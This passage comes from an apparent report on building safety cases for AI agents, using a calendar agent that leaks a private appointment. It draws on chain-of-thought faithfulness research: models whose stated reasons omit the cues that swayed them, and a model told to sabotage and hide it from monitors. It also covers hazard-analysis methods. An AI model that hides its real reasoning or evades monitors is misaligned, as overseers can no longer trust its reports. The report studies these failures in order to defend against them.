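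Isolation can also improve a score for the wrong reason. In a further test, users described their own views before asking a question, and the researchers counted the answers that disagreed with the user. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree half the time. The model disagreed 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. But the researchers think the model had mostly failed to include the user's views in its sub-questions, so it lacked the information needed to flatter the user. They do not count this result as evidence of greater faithfulness.

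### Stated reasons in current models

The best current models are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. However, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), tests from 2025 found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that invent a derivation for an answer they were given, and models that correct a mistake internally but leave it in their written reasoning.

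Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. A test can plant a cue and see whether the reasoning admits its influence.
- The model needs to produce the text in order to compute the answer, but the words do not describe the computation. A test can alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance falls as expected.
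- The model encodes information in its choice of words. A test can paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops.

The 2023 experiment covered the first two. Davies and Bearman found that, by mid-October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported a full set covering all three. A builder who wants to cite a model's stated reasons in a safety case therefore cannot rely on the developer's documents alone for supporting evidence.

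Researchers usually plant the cue in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cue's location matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue about the user's leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, where an agent might find an email or a personal note. Among the answers that followed the user's leanings, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

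All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool. The gap ran from 8 percentage points to 77. Reasoning also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it. An auditor would care most about the share of all cases in which the answer follows the cue and the reasoning is silent:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

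If answers follow the cue half the time and the reasoning records this in 60% of those cases, the reasoning omits the influence in 20% of all cases. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven of the 15 models, sometimes only because reasoning about the user's message got worse. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

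These were questions of opinion, and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves, so the percentages do not apply to the calendar agent. The pattern is still a bad sign for it, because the appointment reaches the model as raw text from `list_events`. The agent could well state its reason for the notice as "inform attendees of the new time" and leave out what prompted the extra detail.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but also that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This distinction matters more as models need less written reasoning. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model tried to identify what Astra had done and what had influenced it from Astra's chain of thought. The second model did worse than it had with the previous model, GPT-5.6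 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in a few tests. In one of these, on health questions, a change OpenAI had introduced shifted the answers, while the reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change.

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. When its chains of reasoning were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), it followed instructions about their form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told not to think about a trivia question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The stored reasoning accurately copies what the model wrote but has no bearing on the answer. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required,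 so the danger seems greatest in easy steps, such as writing a two-line email about a moved meeting.

### Whether separate contexts still help

No one appears to have repeated the 2023 faithfulness experiment on a current reasoning model. The closest recent test measured accuracy rather than faithfulness. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,433 questions that each require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered directly, with all the sub-questions in one prompt, or with one sub-question at a time in separate calls that left out the original question. The researchers checked every decomposition by hand, so wrong answers could not be due to bad decompositions.

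Using separate calls raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on all six question sets, by 1.5 to 22.8 points. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study but now well behind the best, on five of the six, by up to 7.8 points. Decomposed prompting was originally meant to improve accuracy, and that reason for using it has largely disappeared for strong models, at least on questions like these. A builder who adopts it for the records it produces may have to accept lower accuracy.

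Madhwal and colleagues found that decomposed prompting can also help detect errors. When the direct answer and the decomposed answer disagree, the direct answer is more likely to be wrong. For GPT-5.1, using disagreement with the separate-call answer to tell wrong direct answers from right ones scored between 0.65 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes it a useful check, but far from a dependable one. It misses every error that the model repeats in both forms, and in about two-thirds of the disagreements the researchers examined for the strongest models, both answers were wrong. The check also used nearly six times as many tokens as a direct answer.

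When each call has a separate context, text absent from its input cannot influence it, however capable the model is. This may also keep faults from spreading between steps. But a reasoning model may produce a long chain of thought inside each call, and that chain can be unfaithful like any other. Splitting the task gives an inspector exact boundaries between calls, but it doesn't ensure that the reasoning within each call is faithful. Smaller calls reduce the scope for unfaithful reasoning, though someone still has to make sure that each call receives the information it needs.

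### A log of actions and a log of reasons

A step record holds two kinds of material, and one is a log of the agent's tool calls. This log can be exact because the harness runs each call itself and doesn't rely on the model's account of it. For an email, the harness can store the recipient, the full text and the mail server's reply. Builders still have to choose to store these details, as the earlier case of the calendar titles without their descriptions showed. They also need to record what happens inside tools that do more than one thing. If the agent runs a script, a log of the command does not list the files that the script deleted.

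A log of the model's stated reasons can be an incomplete account of what determined the output even if the builder stores every word, and often the builder doesn't have every word. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that the user sees. A summary can drop the hesitations and reversals that an inspector would want, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Davies and Bearman note two reasons for developers to withhold the raw text, which are that competitors could train on it and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. Builders should at least label each step record with the version it holds.

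Even a full and faithful record may not help the person or model that reads it. Li and colleagues had three language models act as a jury on another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. Although the jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, it matched the human verdict 42% of the time, and voting "correct" on every case would have matched it 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, people judged 34 incorrect, and the jury agreed on only 4 of those.

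Stated reasons still have some value. In OpenAI's tests under ordinary conditions, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. But when OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, monitors with access to the actions did much better than those that saw only the reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. For a safety case, it seems sensible to treat stated reasons as leads that may reveal a problem. An innocent explanation from the model should count for little unless the actions support it.

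A careful builder can therefore record what the agent did, which is the first half of the Record premise. For the second half, the harness can store exactly what each call received, which limits what a step could have taken from earlier ones. Finding out what the step did take requires an experiment. An inspector of the calendar agent could replace the clinic's name in the stored calendar result with neutral text of similar length and rerun step 5 several times, since the output varies. If the original input keeps producing notices with the clinic's name and the altered input never does, the calendar entry was the source, whatever reason the agent gave. The inspector can do this only if the builder kept the full input to step 5 and the same version of the model can still be run.

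## Formal hazard decomposition compared with decomposed prompting

The Coverage premise is that the builder has traced every listed harm to the steps that could contribute to it. Step records cannot establish this, because they show only what the agent did on past runs, not what it could do on the next one. Decomposed prompting splits a task into the pieces needed to finish it, so a harm that plays no part in finishing the task has no piece of its own. Safety engineers split the harm instead, but they disagree about which of their several methods suit software.

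### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event down to its causes through AND and OR gates. An event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, while an event above an AND gate needs all of them. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, describes how to work backward from the unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst asks what could cause it, then asks the same question about each cause until only basic events remain.

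Fault tree analysis comes from American missile and space programmes of the 1960s. Analysts covered the whole Minuteman missile with just three fault trees, one of them for accidental ignition of the motor. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and NASA largely avoided such calculations until the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry turned to them after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the American nuclear regulator published the standard manual, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

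With the screener in place, a small fault tree for the calendar agent's leak looks like this:

- Top event: a notice discloses a private detail (AND)
  - The draft contains the private detail (OR)
    - *U*₁: the writing model does not recognise the event title as private
    - *H*: the writing model recognises it but includes it as a helpful explanation
  - The screener misses it (OR)
    - *U*₂: the screening model does not recognise the event title as private
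    - *M*: the screener times out and the harness sends the email anyway

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has four: {*U*₁, *U*₂}, {*U*₁, *M*}, {*H*, *U*₂} and {*H*, *M*}. Each contains two events, so no single lapse seems able to cause a leak.

Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to look for cut sets whose events closely resemble one another, because one shared cause may produce them all. Their example is a set of identical valves with the same manufacturing defect. In the calendar tree, *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the suspicious pair. If the same model writes and screens the notices, and it takes "Riverside follow-up" for a work matter in both roles, then *U*₁ and *U*₂ are a single event, *U*. The tree simplifies to:

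(*U* or *H*) and (*U* or *M*) = *U* or (*H* and *M*)

The minimal cut sets are now {*U*} and {*H*, *M*}. One of them has shrunk from two events to one, and the screener gives no protection against a title that the model misreads. Using a different model as the screener helps only to the extent that the two models misread different titles, which the builder would have to measure.

Engineers can also invert the tree to find the smallest sets of events whose prevention would rule out the leak. Here the sets are *U* with *H* and *U* with *M*. Both include *U*, so making the screener's server more reliable will not be enough by itself.

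The tree also assumes that the title reaches the writing model. If the builder adds this as an event, *T*, under the top AND gate, preventing *T* alone prevents the top event. This is a good argument for giving the writing step only the new time and the attendees' names. This restriction doesn't depend on any model's ability to recognise a medical appointment.

The tree also helps after a leak. An investigator can rule out *M* from a log entry showing that the screener ran. Distinguishing *U* from *H* is harder, because both produce the same email and the model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. A builder who draws the tree early can see which of these questions an investigator could answer from the planned step records.

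Stamatelatos and colleagues state that a fault tree covers one top event and only the faults that the analyst considers realistic, so it does not include every way a system can fail.

### Working up from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Engineers list the parts of a system and the ways each can fail, then trace each failure forward to its effects. For the calendar agent, `list_events` might return an outdated list, so the agent misses a clash. `update_event` might move the wrong meeting, and `send_email` might deliver nothing, so Bob turns up at noon. FMEA can uncover harms that the builder had not listed because it doesn't start from a list of harms.

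Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would probably not uncover the leak, because every tool did what its specification required. A presentation hosted by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, illustrates this problem with two partly overlapping circles, one for scenarios in which something fails and one for unsafe scenarios. The diagram assigns FMEA to failures that are not unsafe. A broken calendar reader that stops the agent altogether would be one of these. The leak belongs among the scenarios that are unsafe although nothing failed.

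Engineers also can't build a fault tree by collecting FMEA tables, as Stamatelatos and colleagues warn. One reason is that an analysis that takes failures one at a time could miss harmful combinations. If the calendar agent writes a draft containing the clinic's name while the screener is down, the name leaks. The analysis could mark both failures as harmless, because a working screener would catch the name and an outage does no harm when the draft is clean.

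A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method common in the chemical industry, looks for deviations from what the designers intended. A team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen with more flow, less flow or reverse flow. Asking about "more information than intended" in the notice would come close to finding the leak. However, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that HAZOP assumes well-defined sections with a clear design intent. An agent that chooses its steps during the run may not have either.

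The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out when it is valid to analyse parts separately and then combine the results. The parts must operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do in the whole, and be free of feedback loops and other indirect interactions. It must also be possible to examine their interactions two at a time. The calendar agent violates at least two of these conditions. It runs in a feedback loop by design, since each tool result shapes the next prompt. Also, a test of the writing step with only the new time in its context is weak evidence of how that step behaves after the model has read the whole calendar.

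### STPA and the four questions about an email

Leveson and Thomas describe System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in commands and feedback as well as in failed parts. In one of their examples, a car-rental company in Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. On ferries, the boats' movement triggered the device, and the disabled cars blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived, even though no part of any car had failed.

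The analysis begins with losses, which are harms that stakeholders will not accept. For the calendar agent, examples are the user losing privacy and an attendee missing a meeting. The analysts then identify hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss under the worst conditions. "An email to Bob contains a detail that is private to the user" is a hazard. The description should not include whether Bob reads the email, because the designer cannot control that. Negating a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.

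Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. The user edits the calendar and approves proposals, and the agent changes events and sends mail. The agent reads the calendar's state with `list_events`. The drawing reveals a gap, because no arrow shows the email's text going back to the user before the agent sends it.

The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, which for `send_email` produce the following table:

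| How the command could be unsafe | Example for `send_email` |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | The agent moves the meeting and does not tell Bob |
| The agent gives it in an unsafe context or form | The agent sends Bob details of an event that he is not attending |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or out of order | The agent announces 3 p.m. before the calendar has accepted the change, or tells Bob after noon |
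| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because sending an email has no duration |

An email also has contents and a recipient, so the second row needs more analysis. For commands with adjustable values, Leveson and Thomas ask whether the value could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. Similarly, a notice can leave out the new time, include more than the new time, or go to the wrong Bob. The original check on step 5 covered a missing time and a wrong recipient, but not the extra information that was leaked.

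The fourth row can become relevant if the design changes. For example, if the agent informed Bob by sharing the user's calendar, it could leave his access open for too long. Leveson and Thomas therefore tell reviewers to verify every "not applicable".

They call the four categories provably complete, but there is no comparable proof for the contexts in which a command is unsafe. The private appointment appears in the table because someone considered what Bob is entitled to know. STPA makes this more likely by requiring analysts to look for circumstances in which even a command that works perfectly would cause harm, but it doesn't guarantee it.

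In the last stage, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why the system might carry out a safe one badly. For the disclosure to Bob, they could include these:

- The model receives the event title but does not interpret it as medical.
- The calendar has no field for who may know about an event, so the agent never gets that information.
- The builder's instructions tell the agent to explain every change, and the agent follows them.
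- The user allows the agent to tell Carol about the appointment, and the mail system forwards Carol's mail to an assistant.

A better screener might help with the first scenario, but the others need a new data field, new instructions or a change outside the agent. Analysts may still overlook scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure meant to help beginners who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps. This suggests completeness was harder to check for scenarios than for the table of commands.

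Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. Their criticism of fault trees is somewhat too broad, because Stamatelatos and colleagues allow human and software errors as basic events and say that trees often cross system boundaries. In the calendar tree, *U* and *H* are misjudgements by a working model, not broken parts. A fault tree can represent the leak once somebody has thought of it. STPA's advantage is that its questions may lead an analyst to think of it.

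Both methods depend on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts with the same sources to produce different control structures and hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make judgements open to inspection but do not eliminate them.

### From losses to rules that software can enforce

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to the calendar agent and use it to derive rules for the harness. They first identify what each affected person values, which is privacy for the user and timely news for the other attendees. They invert these values to get two losses, a leak of private information and a late update. They then ask which agent behaviour could cause each loss and whether the loss is important enough to address. The two resulting requirements are that notices contain only essential details and go out promptly.

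Software can't enforce a word like "essential" or "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues turn each requirement into a specification:

- Information flow: all details of an event are private to anyone who is not attending it. Information derived from those details is at least as private. Each `send_email` call must exclude data that is private to its recipient, though the user may confirm a different label.
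- Order of calls: each `update_event` call must be followed directly by one `send_email` call to every attendee.

The first rule removes event *U* from the fault tree. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so its details are kept private from him whether or not any model recognises the title as medical. The harness can confirm that he is not attending from the attendee list, which is much more reliable than a second opinion from a language model.

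Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing the specifications with software outside the agent that intercepts each tool call and applies four kinds of rule. A blocklist forbids some flows, such as private data going into an email. A mustlist requires others, such as a notice after each update. An allowlist lets safe actions proceed without asking the user, and a confirmation rule sends doubtful cases to the user. The researchers want tools to label their data so that these rules can be applied. For example, an event title might be tagged "private", or "unsure" when nobody knows whether it contains personal information.

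They then test the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Their model contains execution steps, tools and labelled messages, and it defines a leak as private data reaching a tool not authorised to have it. The Alloy Analyzer searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed bound. It quickly finds sequences that leak private data into an email when the rules are absent, but none when they are applied. Harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying people, are still possible under the rules.

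An exhaustive search is stronger evidence than a set of test runs because it includes sequences of tool calls that nobody thought to test. But it checks a model of the agent's tools in which labels are always correct and rules always apply. If a calendar wrongly tags the appointment "public", the real agent can still leak it. The search also doesn't cover sequences longer than its bound. Doshi and colleagues leave the software that would intercept real tool calls to future work.

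Deciding what counts as derived information may be the hardest part. A language model writes the notice after reading the whole calendar, so every word could in principle derive from the private appointment. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks any email after a call to `list_events`. In the five-step task, the agent always calls `list_events` first, so this policy would block every notice and break the rule about informing attendees. Their more flexible alternative hides unrelated events from the model before it writes. This amounts to preventing event *T* and lets the agent satisfy both specifications.

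### Comparing the two kinds of decomposition

Decomposed prompting shares the word "decomposition" with hazard analysis but differs from it on most points that matter for coverage:

| | Decomposed prompting | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is divided | A task | One unwanted event | Losses and the commands that could cause them |
| When the division stops | The model has enough answers to finish | The analyst reaches events with known failure rates, or goes lower to expose dependencies | Each command has answers to the four questions, with scenarios for each unsafe case |
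| How the parts combine | Answers feed later questions, and the last answer is the result | AND and OR gates | Links from scenarios to unsafe commands, hazards and losses |
| Omitted actions | A skipped sub-question leaves no entry | Present if the analyst adds them | One of the four questions asks about them |
| Interactions | Text passed from one call to the next | Combinations of events and shared causes | Commands, feedback and conflicts between controllers |
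| Test of completeness | None beyond a correct final answer | Expert review | Every command and category, plus expert review of contexts |
| Fixed before the run | Often not | Yes | Yes |

The combining rules show most clearly why five passed checks did not make the task safe. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) explains how to convert a description of success into one of failure. If all the parts of a flow path must work, the path fails when any of them fails, so the parts go under an OR gate. If either of two backups is enough, the function fails only when both fail, so they go under an AND gate.

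The calendar agent's five steps must all succeed for Bob to get the right time, so their failures are the five inputs to an OR gate. None of those failures occurred in the leak, so the gate correctly indicates that the task of moving the meeting did not fail. But "the task fails" and "a notice discloses something private" are different top events, and each needs its own fault tree. Decomposed prompting provides the structure for only the first tree.

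Beginning with failure also has a practical advantage. Stamatelatos and colleagues observe that people agree more easily on what counts as failure than on what counts as success. People may disagree about whether a flight that was slower than planned was a success, but they agree that a crash is a failure. Likewise, two reviewers could disagree about what makes a good notice, but both would reject one that names a sexual health clinic.

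Omissions are a weak point of decomposed prompting. Khot and colleagues observed that a decomposer can skip a word in a list, and each recorded sub-answer can still be correct when this happens. With STPA, the builder would explicitly consider the effects of a missing action, such as when the agent moves a meeting with four attendees but writes to only three, even if this has never happened in a test run.

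STPA examines commands, so a fixed analysis does not become outdated just because an agent chooses its steps during the run. The last row of the table therefore favours decomposed prompting less than it might seem to. The calendar agent has only two tools that change anything, and four questions apply to each, which makes eight questions about the agent's commands, however many steps a run takes and in whatever order. Adding a tool adds four more questions and may change the answers to the old ones.

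This advantage shrinks as tools become more general. For an agent that can run any command on a computer, "run a command" is a single action with an enormous number of unsafe contexts. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent with a broad purpose.

The two kinds of decomposition can still work together if the builder does the hazard analysis first. The fault tree shows that the event title should not reach the writing step, and decomposed prompting can run that step in a separate call that never receives the title. In this order, the methods support a limited form of the Coverage premise. The builder can show that someone asked all four questions about every command and linked each unsafe answer to a listed loss, but not that the lists of losses and unsafe contexts are complete.

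### Language models as hazard analysts

Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, so researchers have begun to give it to language models, usually split into steps. This is a form of decomposed prompting, and as with other forms, each step can look reasonable while the result omits something important.

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Idaho National Laboratory, are developing such a system for nuclear reactors. They say that when a model writes a fault tree directly from a description, it can leave out components, use several names for the same part and fail to connect failures to functions. Their system first builds a schema, a structured list of functions, configurations, systems, components and failure modes. One step extracts these items from the text, and another works out how they relate. A third attaches failure modes from a fixed catalogue, such as "fail to start" for a pump, so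 the model can't invent its own. An engineer reviews, corrects and approves the schema, and conversion rules then turn it into a fault tree.

Kim and colleagues score a generated tree by comparing its minimal cut sets with those of an expert's tree. This is sensible because trees that look different can have the same logic. Precision is the share of generated cut sets that appear in the expert's tree, and recall is the share of the expert's cut sets that appear in the generated tree. The F1 score combines the two.

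For example, a cooling system might have two backup trains, each with a pump and a heat exchanger. The system fails if at least one part in each train fails, which gives four two-event cut sets. If the generated tree leaves out the second heat exchanger, it contains only two of the four. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 score is 0.67.

Now suppose that both trains also depend on one power supply, and that the generated tree omits only that. The expert's tree has a fifth cut set, the power supply alone, and the generated tree has the other four. Recall is now 80% and F1 has risen to 0.89, even though the missing event can disable the whole system by itself. Exact matching counts every cut set equally, so anyone who uses it should report missing one-event cut sets separately. The same applies to the calendar agent, where the shared misreading *U* is the most important cut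 set.

Kim and colleagues report no scores and leave the comparison with expert trees for nuclear case studies to future work. Their procedure is promising, but the paper does not yet provide evidence that it produces good trees.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a benchmark of 3,000 real hazard analyses by car-safety engineers. In every case the car produces drive force that nobody asked for, but circumstances such as the road, the weather, the speed and the people nearby vary. A model first describes the hazardous event, the harm and the people at risk. It then rates how common the situation is, how severe the harm would be and how well the people involved could avoid it. A table in the industry standard ISO 26262 converts these three ratings into a safety level that determines how strict the later engineering must be.

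The test covered nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The best macro-F1 score for the safety level was 0.261. A perfect score is 1, and each level counts equally, however rare it is. A baseline of a few simple rules, such as rating any accident with a pedestrian as most severe, scored 0.171. The baseline beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at rating the safety level, and 13 at rating how well people could avoid the harm.

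Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but classify risk poorly. Judging by their scores, the descriptions also have a serious weakness. On a scale from 0 to 1, models given worked examples scored between 0.956 and 0.999 for identifying the people at risk. The best score for the chain of causes in the hazardous event was 0.200. In one example, the reference describes a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and left out the distance. Such omissions matter for coverage because whether an action is hazardous depends on its context.

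Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them much more likely to wrongly rate a case as needing no safety level, which is a dangerous error. Averaged over the nine models, the share of cases with this error rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Among cases that needed the most demanding level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Overall accuracy still improved for several models, probably because "no safety level" is a very common correct answer. A team that tracked only accuracy could therefore have adopted the more dangerous prompt.

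The benchmark also shows how one wrong step affects the result. For a pedestrian crossing 33 metres ahead of a slowing car, a model rated exposure and severity correctly but rated the accident as much harder to avoid than the engineers did. The fixed table, working correctly, then gave level D instead of B. This error was on the cautious side, but the table would not catch an error in the other direction either.

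A hazard analysis can also resemble an expert's without being valid. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of a chemical process and compared the resulting worksheets with an expert's. All four models scored above 86% on similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures. These models, among them GPT-4o, are now far behind the best, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between similarity and validity is still a good reason not to grade a hazard analysis by its resemblance to an expert's.

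### Making the software ask every question

Ordinary code can prevent some omissions without a better model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool in which code controls the list of questions. After the model has named the controllers and their actions, the code creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies, so it can't accidentally skip a question.

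However, the model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely, and the code creates slots only for what the model has listed. If the model omits the mail system's ability to forward messages, the tool will fill every slot without covering forwarding. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A longer list is not necessarily better, but a fourfold difference under the same procedure shows that filling every slot does not make two analyses equally thorough.

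The slots can also hide failures. DeepSeek-V3 returned eight answers that broke off partway, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The log records the interruptions, but someone who reads only the finished table could mistake "not applicable" for a judgement that no hazard exists, so "unanswered" would be a safer label.

Tetteh and colleagues then ran STPA on the tool itself, treating the model, the validators and the engineer as controllers. This revealed hazards such as a model call that nobody logs, or a report that goes out with unresolved errors. From these they derived 8 principles for governing the tool, in addition to 21 for the quality of its analyses. When they analysed the tool, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all 8 governance principles and 18 of the 21 others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered 3 of the governance principles and 12 of the others.

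These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test used a keyword search to determine whether an analysis covered a principle, and the prompt already contained all 29 principles. With no principles in the prompt, the GPT-4o pair covered more of the governance set, 6 of 8 in one run and 4.7 on average over three. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump in coverage with the fullest set of principles disappeared when they repeated the test under more controlled conditions. The comparison still suggests that stronger models notice more, but it doesn't show that they can derive a complete set of safeguards unaided.

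### When a draft narrows the search

Engineers commonly review a model's draft hazard analysis and add whatever is missing. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that this can leave the team worse off than if the engineer had worked alone. The draft defines what kind of hazard to look for, and checking its entries takes time away from searching for others. Engineers may also doubt a hazard that is missing from the draft, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

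Siddique expresses the argument as a formula. For one reviewer, the expected share of hazards found is:

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *k* × *h*

Here *d* is the share of hazards in the model's draft, *h* is the share the engineer would find alone, and *k* is the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains after the four effects. Siddique supposes that the draft contains 65% of the hazards and that the engineer would find 85% alone. Multiplying the four effects gives *k* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. The team would then find 68% of the hazards, well below the engineer's 85%.

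Siddique chose these values for illustration, so the 68% is not an estimate of what happens in practice. With these values, the draft would need to contain about 84% of the hazards for reviewing it to match working alone (Siddique gives 74%, which does not follow from the formula). A better model or a more sceptical reviewer could reverse the conclusion. The nearest measured evidence Siddique cites comes from outside safety engineering. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

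The remedy is to change the order of work. If the engineer completes an analysis first and then asks the model for gaps, Siddique's formula gives 90%. The formula assumes that the engineer keeps every original finding, so the result cannot fall below the 85% for the engineer alone. If people and the model work separately and then merge their lists, the formula gives 88%, assuming three analysts. With one analyst, it gives 84%, slightly worse than the engineer alone but still far better than reviewing a draft.

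Suppose a model drafts a list of hazards for the calendar agent containing wrong addresses, failed deliveries and duplicate emails. A reviewer could confirm that each hazard is real and has a check without ever asking what a correctly delivered email might disclose. The builder would then have repeated the original mistake, even though every entry on the list was correct.

The safer order takes little extra work for an agent this small. The builder and someone who receives its notices can answer the eight questions on one page, then ask a model for contexts they missed. Siddique notes that two finished hazard tables can look identical even if engineers reasoned through one and merely accepted the other. The builder should therefore keep the dated page from before the model contributed, so that an auditor can see which hazards people found on their own.

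## Checking single steps and the growth of errors over long tasks

A hazard analysis identifies which harms the builder of the calendar agent should prevent and where each could arise. Each of those places needs a check, and the Checks premise requires every check to catch bad steps at a known rate. Small miss rates matter more as tasks get longer, because an agent that takes hundreds of steps has hundreds of chances to make a rare error.

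### What makes a step checkable

A check needs a stated criterion, such as "the two times overlap." A criterion like "the notice is appropriate" leaves the checker to decide what "appropriate" means. The checker also needs enough context to apply the criterion, and checking should take less effort than redoing the work. A summary of 40 documents may have a clear criterion and all its sources attached, yet take as long to check as to write.

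*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured the effect of missing context. In a simulated customer-support desk, an agent must look up an order, read the refund policy, confirm that the customer is eligible, refund the right amount and reply. Mohammadi used 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the customer received the same reply as in the correct version. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking eligibility.

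A language model given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical to those in the faulty runs. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

The builder therefore needs two numbers for each check: its catch rate and its rate of false alarms on comparable good steps.

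### Fixed rules and the onboarding study

A fixed rule is code that tests a written condition. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it guarantees only the condition its author wrote, so it can miss faults the author didn't cover. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every planted fault of four types but none of the other two types, fetching the wrong record and adding an invented promise to the reply. An extra rule about the order of calls caught all 50 wrong fetches, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a live agent that the original rules had passed.

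Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested a rule that stops a model from being too lenient. A contact-centre company supplied 166 synthetic profiles of new employees, with details such as seniority, type of employment and access to data. For each profile, a model chose standard scrutiny, enhanced scrutiny or mandatory human approval. Company policy requires human approval for managers and contractors with high data access, who made up 43 of the profiles.

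Qwen2.5, a small open-weight model, sent none of the 43 profiles that needed human approval to a person. It chose "enhanced" for all of them, which is one level too low. Its accuracy on whether a profile needed human approval was still 74%, because the other 123 profiles did not need it.

The researchers then added a floor. Code works out the minimum level from the profile and compares it with the model's choice:

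executed level = the stricter of the model's choice and the policy minimum

If the model's answer is unreadable, the code applies the policy on its own. This floor keeps every profile from falling below the minimum, however poor the model is, and all 43 profiles that needed approval went to a person. The floor cannot correct unnecessary escalations. Llama 3.1, the other model in the test, escalated all 43 without the floor but also escalated 10 people who did not need approval. With the floor, it still escalated 8 people unnecessarily.

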